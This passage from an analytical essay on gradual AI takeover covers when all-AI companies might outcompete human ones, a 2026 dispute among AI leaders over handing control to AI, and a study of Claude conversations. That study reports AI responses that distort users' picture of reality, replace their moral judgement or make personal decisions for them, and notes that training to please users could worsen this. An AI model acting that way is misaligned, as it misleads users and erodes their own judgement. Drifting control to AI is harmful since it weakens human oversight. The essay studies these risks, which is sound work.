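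The political consequences would differ too. If AIs gradually replaced people inside mixed companies, employees in every industry would have time to notice and enough bargaining power to object. If all-AI companies outcompeted human ones, whole workforces would lose that power at once. An economy of a few giant companies would also be closer to a singleton than to Bostrom's crowd of competitors.

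Imas and colleagues think that today's AIs are well below the threshold. They cite 2025 research in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, partly because they lost information when handing over work. In other experiments, adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39% to 70% worse. Copies of one AI model may eventually have an advantage over people, since they can share their complete working state and pursue a common goal. Imas and colleagues call their formula a little "ad hoc" and do not offer these scenarios as forecasts, so the existence of a threshold matters more than its exact position.

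### Would people hand over control willingly?

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether humans should hand control to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases it should. The article also quotes earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had written a few days earlier that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Castro reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

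Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should answer to democratic processes even if it could make better decisions, and that letting an AI drive a car or design a cancer drug is very different from letting it govern. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its original report.

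The dispute is weak evidence about what anyone would do, because the claim about Anthropic's employees comes from unnamed sources and the executives compete for the same customers and investors. But none of these three leaders publicly defended government by AI, which counts against the idea that AI companies openly plan a handover.

All three companies also build AI that does more and more work by itself, which matters more for the economic route. In its stock market filing, Anthropic said that Claude had written over 90% of the contributions to its code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is clear for one car, but much less clear for a ministry in which AIs draft the rules, assess the applications and hear the appeals. Kulveit and colleagues' argument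 depends only on this kind of delegation, which can happen without anyone voting for it.

In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a personal essay, Ball writes that when human managers only slow a company down, its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to AI, whatever they think about human control in general. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman acknowledged the same problem and said that companies would have to guard against both accidental and intentional transfers of control. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi argues that AI companies reject a handover but have no stable alternative, and that the only one he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

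Ordinary users provide more direct evidence, though only about their private lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, replace their moral judgements or make personal decisions for them. The most common severe risk, distorting someone's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

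Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why, and the kinds of people who submitted ratings may have changed. Users rated these cases more positively than average, so companies that train AI to please its users could make the problem worse. Some people asked the AI to write complete messages to a partner, sent them unchanged, and later regretted it because the words were not their own.
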